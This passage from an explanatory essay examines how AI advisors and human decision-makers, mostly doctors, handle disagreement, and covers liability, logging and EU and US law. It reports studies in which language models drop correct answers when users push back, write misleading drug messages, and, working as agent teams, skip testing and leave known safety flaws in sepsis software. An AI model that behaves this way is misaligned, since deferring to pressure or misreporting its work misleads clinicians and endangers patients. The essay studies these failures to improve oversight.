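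Another experiment examined groups in which one person had less power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior". Every group made decisions both with and without a language model that raised counterarguments. Participants, especially the junior members, were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when they had the model. But more satisfied groups don't necessarily make more accurate decisions, and neither experiment shows that an AI devil's advocate improves decisions in a real organisation.

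### Does an AI advisor keep its objection?

A human dissenter may give in when a superior pushes back, and language models often do the same. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

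The larger figure arose because the experimenters knew the answers and argued for the right one whenever the model was wrong, so the apparent benefit may not carry over to a doctor who disputes an AI's advice without knowing who is right. If the AI gives way to whoever pushes back, its agreement provides no independent support for the doctor's view. Rebuttals with citations were the most likely to move models from right answers to wrong ones, which is worrying because a mistaken expert can often cite a source.

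In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a reply in conversation than when they judged both arguments side by side. The models were also more easily swayed by detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. So if a doctor persuades a hospital's AI to withdraw a serious warning, the software could give both positions to a fresh copy of the model, without saying which came from the doctor, and record its answer.

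Models can also fail to object. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write messages telling people to avoid one drug and take another instead, although both names referred to the same drug. The models could match the names, but some still wrote the misleading message every time. The models refused more often when the instructions included a reminder to recall the facts and permission to refuse.

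Developers can make this worse by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too eager to please. The company later said it had not been testing updates for sycophancy when deciding whether to release them. The models in all these studies are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models. An organisation should test the model it uses and retest it after every update.

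In the pneumonia case, suppose the AI recommends admission and the doctor types, "Her oxygen is 96% on repeat." If the AI then agrees to send the woman home, it has responded to new evidence. If the doctor instead types, "I've seen hundreds of these and she's fine," and the AI agrees, it has probably just deferred to the doctor. A log that saved only the final advice would show agreement in both cases, and if the woman came back sicker, the hospital might conclude that the AI had missed the danger.

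The record should therefore capture the AI's first stated position, its confidence and the time before the person replies, and then the reply and any later position. Reviewers could then count how often the AI changes its position without new information. Even the first position is independent only if the AI has not already seen the person's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI tended to repeat doctors' diagnoses.

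### What the developers say their models should do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the assistant should not change its stance just to agree with the user. If the assistant notices that a conversation may be heading away from the user's long-term goals, it should point this out briefly and then respect the user's decision.

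Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should similarly say when a course of action seems mistaken, while respecting the final decision of the people it works for. It can propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but it must not resist through deception or sabotage. It may also report a concern through a designated channel if it has approval from someone with the authority to give it.

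Under both documents, an AI advisor can object to a person's decision but can't block it. That suits a system whose role is to advise. The rest of the procedure is up to the organisation that uses the system, because neither document can make a hospital store the objection or a doctor answer it. The documents also describe what the companies intend, and the experiments on sycophancy show that models don't always behave as intended.

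### When AI agents check each other

If people are too busy to answer every objection, an organisation might ask AI agents to criticise each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, an AI had to build software that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the AI had to choose between safety and cost.

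Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others, all running on the same model. The teams generally built less safe software than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two others.

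Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software or fix the dangers they found. They tended to treat this as someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Another model identified these behaviours from transcripts, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy.

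Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of making the teams safer, some of which closely resemble procedures for human dissent.

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work and can hold it back until they approve | Did not reliably help |
| Agents must report safety concerns to the manager, who decides what to do | Did not reliably help |
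| Every agent is told that it is responsible for safety | Did not reliably help |
| One agent leads on safety and can change any part of the software | Helped, but unevenly across models |
| One agent leads on safety, and the manager also writes a safety document | Helped most reliably |

On average across the models, naming a safety lead added 26 percentage points to the share of sepsis cases caught, and adding the document brought the gain to 32 points. Review did not reliably help, which is surprising because reviewers had the power to delay. However, each review covered only one agent's part of the software, and a part can pass inspection even if the whole is dangerous. Telling reviewers to consider the whole system did not reliably help either. Having agents report concerns to a manager also failed, perhaps because an agent that never tests the finished software has nothing to report.

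A second task, building a system to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, gave broadly similar results, but the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points) and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. All the models came from Anthropic. A safer system can also have drawbacks, since software that catches more sepsis leads to more patients being treated and higher costs.

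The Iraq estimate had a similar weakness. The Energy Department was responsible for its view of the tubes, the State Department for its text box and the CIA for its papers. No dissenter had the authority to make the others resolve the question before the estimate went out. An organisation that lets an AI advisor object to serious decisions should name one person who must answer those objections, can look at the whole case, and can hold up the decision in the meantime. AI agents are not hospital staff or intelligence analysts, and no study has yet tested this arrangement with an AI advisor. For that reason, and because delay can be dangerous in an emergency, the organisation should start with decisions that can safely wait.

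## Do disagreement records make people accountable or defensive?

When an organisation names one person to answer an AI advisor's objections, it also makes clear who to blame if an answer proves wrong. That person may think harder about each objection, or may choose whichever answer will be easiest to defend later. Logging people's overrides can have the same effects.

### Who appears in the record

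People who see records as a fair way to assign responsibility argue that without them, the doctor is the obvious person to blame, because the doctor's signature is on the patient's chart. In the pneumonia case, only the complete record could clear the doctor of ignoring a warning. A record can also help a doctor who followed bad advice, because it preserves the advice and its stated confidence. Records from many cases may show that managers had known for months that staff were dismissing a faulty alert.

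The objection is that the log covers only the last decision in a long series. It records who overrode the AI and when, but rarely who bought the software, set the alert threshold at 10%, or decided how many patients each doctor would see in a shift. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person left with the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

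One of the deaths at Penda Health's clinics shows how this could happen. The AI recommended oxygen for an infant, but red pop-ups did not appear reliably that month. A log that held only the warning and the clinician's notes would have made the clinician look negligent. To judge the case fairly, a reviewer would also need to know about the software fault.

### How mock jurors treat an ignored warning

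In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), Bettelheim describes experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in the journal NEJM AI. Participants considered a malpractice suit against a radiologist. In one version, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died.

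Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff when an AI had flagged the bleed the radiologist missed, compared with half when the AI had missed it too. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, and a smaller share did when it had not. The radiologist made the same mistake either way, so the difference came from the AI's result.

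The effect on a whole jury could be larger. Suppose 12 jurors vote independently before they discuss the case. If each has a 50% chance of siding with the plaintiff, about 39% of juries would start with a majority for the plaintiff. If each has a 72.9% chance, about 92% would. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so these percentages are not predictions of verdicts.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist. Some learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Among participants who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, learning this rate reduced the proportion siding with the plaintiff from half to a third. They may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if an AI that seldom misses one had missed it. Participants were also more lenient towards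 a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew the AI's false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are wrong.

Bernstein and colleagues later found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. A radiologist who records a reading, sees the AI's flag and then records a second reading would have evidence of that check. Bettelheim asks whether doctors have time to double-check. Radiologists in the German screening programme, where alerts were rare, did have time.

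### AI advice as a legal shield

Agreeing with the AI may also protect a doctor. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. US juries decide malpractice cases, whereas German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the physicians stood in for those experts.

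All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened because of her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Rejecting one dose meant giving the other, so simply comparing "accepted" with "rejected" mixes up disagreeing with the AI and departing from standard care. The table separates them by grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

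| Who gave the rating | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Unusual | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

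In all six rows, the same treatment looked more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant in four of them and largest when German physicians judged an unusual dose. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, also found that accepting an AI's advice lowered perceived liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI, but their results also suggest that the law gives doctors a reason to follow the AI's advice. The effect is modest, since every average rating was above the midpoint of 4, and even doctors who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice were rated more reasonable than not. The analysis also excluded nearly half of the US participants because they did not finish or failed attention checks.

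In both sets of experiments, the patient was harmed. A doctor who rightly overrides an AI and spares a patient needless surgery will not be sued for it, so no jury considers that case. Doctors therefore face legal risk for bad overrides without getting matching credit for good ones.

### Whether people defer when the AI's answer stays on file

The experiment with a rigged AI in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* also tested whether a permanent record changes what radiologists do. The experimenter told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that nobody would save the results. The AI's results were otherwise identical.

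| The AI's mistake | Radiologists made the same mistake: results kept | Radiologists made the same mistake: results deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Called a healthy chest "abnormal" | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Called a cancer "normal" | 33.0% | 26.7% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it was small. Five radiologists each read eight such images, so 5.5 percentage points is about two of the 40 readings. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them, so the study can't show how strongly a real record would affect them. Still, it is direct evidence that people disagree less with an AI when a record of the disagreement will be kept.

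Deleting the AI's results would be a poor solution because it would destroy evidence that could clear a doctor or expose faulty software. The same experiment suggests it would be better to keep the results on file and have the software draw a box around each suspicious area. In a further session that did this, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers the AI had missed, instead of 33.0%. That session always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

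Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, meaning tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves. A simple model shows how a record could encourage it. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a flag only if p × V × D is less than C, where p is the chance that the flag is right, V is the chance of losing a lawsuit after a missed finding, D is the damage from losing, and C is the trouble of ordering another scan. If the radiologist dismisses flags with up to a 3% chance of being right when V is 50%, a record of the flag that raises V to 72.9% would lower that limit to about 2.1%.

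The radiologist would now order scans for flags with, say, a 2.5% chance of being right, and 39 out of 40 of those scans would find nothing. The extra scans are not necessarily a mistake, since the fortieth might save a life. But the patient's interests should determine when to scan, and in this example only the radiologist's legal risk has changed.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

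Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for how a decision turned out, from process accountability, where they answer for how they reached it. According to Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, accountability best encourages careful thought when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience. They should also not know the audience's views, and the audience should care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular answer. People tend to agree with the audience if they know what it wants, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

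By these standards, a typical override box is badly designed. It appears after the doctor has made a decision, so it invites the doctor to justify it. If managers also rank staff by how rarely they leave an AI's warnings unresolved, staff know which answer managers prefer. Asking for the doctor's own view before showing the AI's advice fits the research much better.

Process accountability is not always better. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time, but the latter were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

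Forecasters in a tournament answer many questions and learn the results, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but a doctor in a malpractice case is judged on one patient. Suppose 100 doctors each reasonably send home a patient with a 14% risk of serious decline. About 14 of those patients will get much worse. If hospitals judge each doctor by the result, about 14 doctors will be in trouble for making the same decision as the others, and all 100 will learn to admit the next such patient.

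Hospitals should therefore judge a single override by the doctor's reasoning and the information available at the time, and use outcomes only to judge many overrides together. People judged on their reasoning can still protect themselves by writing good reasons they don't act on, as doctors did when they promised monitoring that never took place. A reviewer can catch some of this by checking whether the doctor ordered the promised test.

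### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to keep automatic logs, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
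| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Only one of those standards was out by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Some systems may be exempt from the rules for longer. According to Cooley, a supplier that lawfully sells a system before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

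Even once it applies, the logging rule will require much less than a disagreement record. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, calls for logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't mention overrides. The rule is more specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when someone used the system, the database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. They don't have to include whether those people agreed with the match.

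The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many medical cases. In the English X-ray trial, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days for cancer patients whose AI result and report were both normal. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted many of these patients' logs before anyone knew there was a case to review, and a lawsuit would come even later.

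The same article gives some protection to the people doing the checking by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A clinician who had 20 seconds per case and no power to stop the system could argue that the hospital had broken this rule. The record would need to include the clinician's workload to prove it.

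The European Commission's *Article 14* will also require suppliers to design their systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on suppliers does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause people to rely on AI too much. Suppliers may lack information themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that build hiring tools on another company's language model and struggle to get the technical details they need to show that they comply. The recruiter who uses the finished tool may then be unable to oversee it properly, even though the recruiter makes the final decision.

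US rules for certified health-record software come closer to requiring a disagreement record. The software must let users give feedback on rule-based decision support and let the hospital export that feedback, along with the advice, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. This requirement does not cover predictive tools, which include most AI. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers of those tools must instead disclose information such as the intended use, known risks, training data and outside testing. The rules therefore do not require both a way to record feedback and these disclosures for the same tool.

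The second requirement may soon disappear, because a proposed rule known as HTI-5 would remove these AI "model cards", according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a page from ASTP/ONC, the federal office that writes the rules. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office argues the disclosures have not proved clinically useful and also cites the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026. If it takes effect, a reviewer will find it harder to learn what the supplier knew about a tool's weaknesses, while the hospital could still log every doctor who overrode it.

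### California's split decision

California considered protecting clinicians who disagree with AI but adopted only part of the plan. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic commentary by Azra Bihorac, compares the bills Governor Gavin Newsom decided on in September 2026.

Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. It also bars AI from independently doing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. On 30 September, he vetoed AB 2575, which would have banned retaliation against clinicians who override decision-support software. It would also have limited a legal defence in which a defendant blames the harm on a clinician's failure to override the AI.

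In his veto message, Newsom objected that the ban on retaliation would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. This concern is reasonable, because if a hospital disciplines a nurse for ignoring a sepsis alert, someone has to decide whether ignoring it was good nursing or a dangerous mistake. But a panel of clinicians could decide that, so his objection does not rule out protection against retaliation. He did not discuss the limit on the legal defence in the message, so his reasons for rejecting it are unknown.

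Nonalgorithmic points out that existing professional duties and liability rules still apply. AB 1979 strengthens the principle that the judgement belongs to clinicians, and a hospital or software company could cite that principle to argue that the responsibility does too. AB 2575 would have limited one version of that argument.

### Ways to protect people who override

| Remedy | Support so far | Main drawback |
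|---|---|---|
| Record the AI's error rate beside its advice | Mock-jury experiments | Overriding a very accurate AI may look worse |
| Look again after the AI disagrees, and record it | Mock-jury experiments | Takes time |
| Record the organisation's choices too | Recommended, not tested | The organisation has to collect evidence against itself |
| Keep discussion of mistakes confidential | Already part of US law | Patients can't see the discussion |
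| Ban retaliation | Vetoed in California | Doesn't stop patients from suing |
| Shield doctors from liability | The American Medical Association wants it | Doctors have less reason to catch the AI's mistakes |

Recording the error rate is the most promising of these, because it has experimental support and software can do it automatically. In the German screening programme, the great majority of alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. A juror who knew that would understand why a careful radiologist dismisses many alerts. The error rate has to come from the same software version, alert threshold and type of patient as the case in question, since alerts are right less often where cancer is rare.

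Recording the organisation's choices answers the objection about blame most directly. In the pneumonia case, a second page could record who approved the 10% threshold and on what evidence, how many alerts the doctor saw that shift, how many patients they were responsible for, and which faults staff had already reported. Most of this is the same for every case in a given month, so the hospital could write it once and link to it.

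Banking offers a precedent for treating overrides as evidence about the system. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to evaluate why staff overrode their models and to track how the overrides performed. The regulators considered frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, a sign that the model needed revision. A hospital that adopted this approach would look for faults in the alert before questioning the doctor's judgment, though it would still need to check for bad overrides.

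Confidential review can help people learn without hiding the facts. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, but it doesn't protect the patient's medical record. A hospital could therefore keep the disagreement record with the chart, where patients and courts can get it, and keep only the later discussion of what went wrong confidential. This would also respect the wishes of patients who told researchers they want a full explanation when their doctor and an AI disagree.

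The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a separate brief in which the association gives doctors, developers and health organisations distinct responsibilities. Dividing responsibility this way makes sense, since each group controls different things. Broad protection for physicians is harder to justify. If it covered a doctor who accepted obviously wrong advice, deferring to the AI would be even safer for doctors than it is now, and an injured patient would have to seek compensation from someone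 else.

Hospitals can reduce one pressure to defer without waiting for lawmakers. In most software, overriding the AI's advice requires a written reason, while accepting it takes one click, which gives a tired doctor another incentive to agree. The software could instead choose cases at random before the advice appears, and ask for a reason in those cases whether the doctor accepts or overrides it. Agreeing would then save no work, and reviewers would also learn why doctors followed advice that turned out to be wrong.
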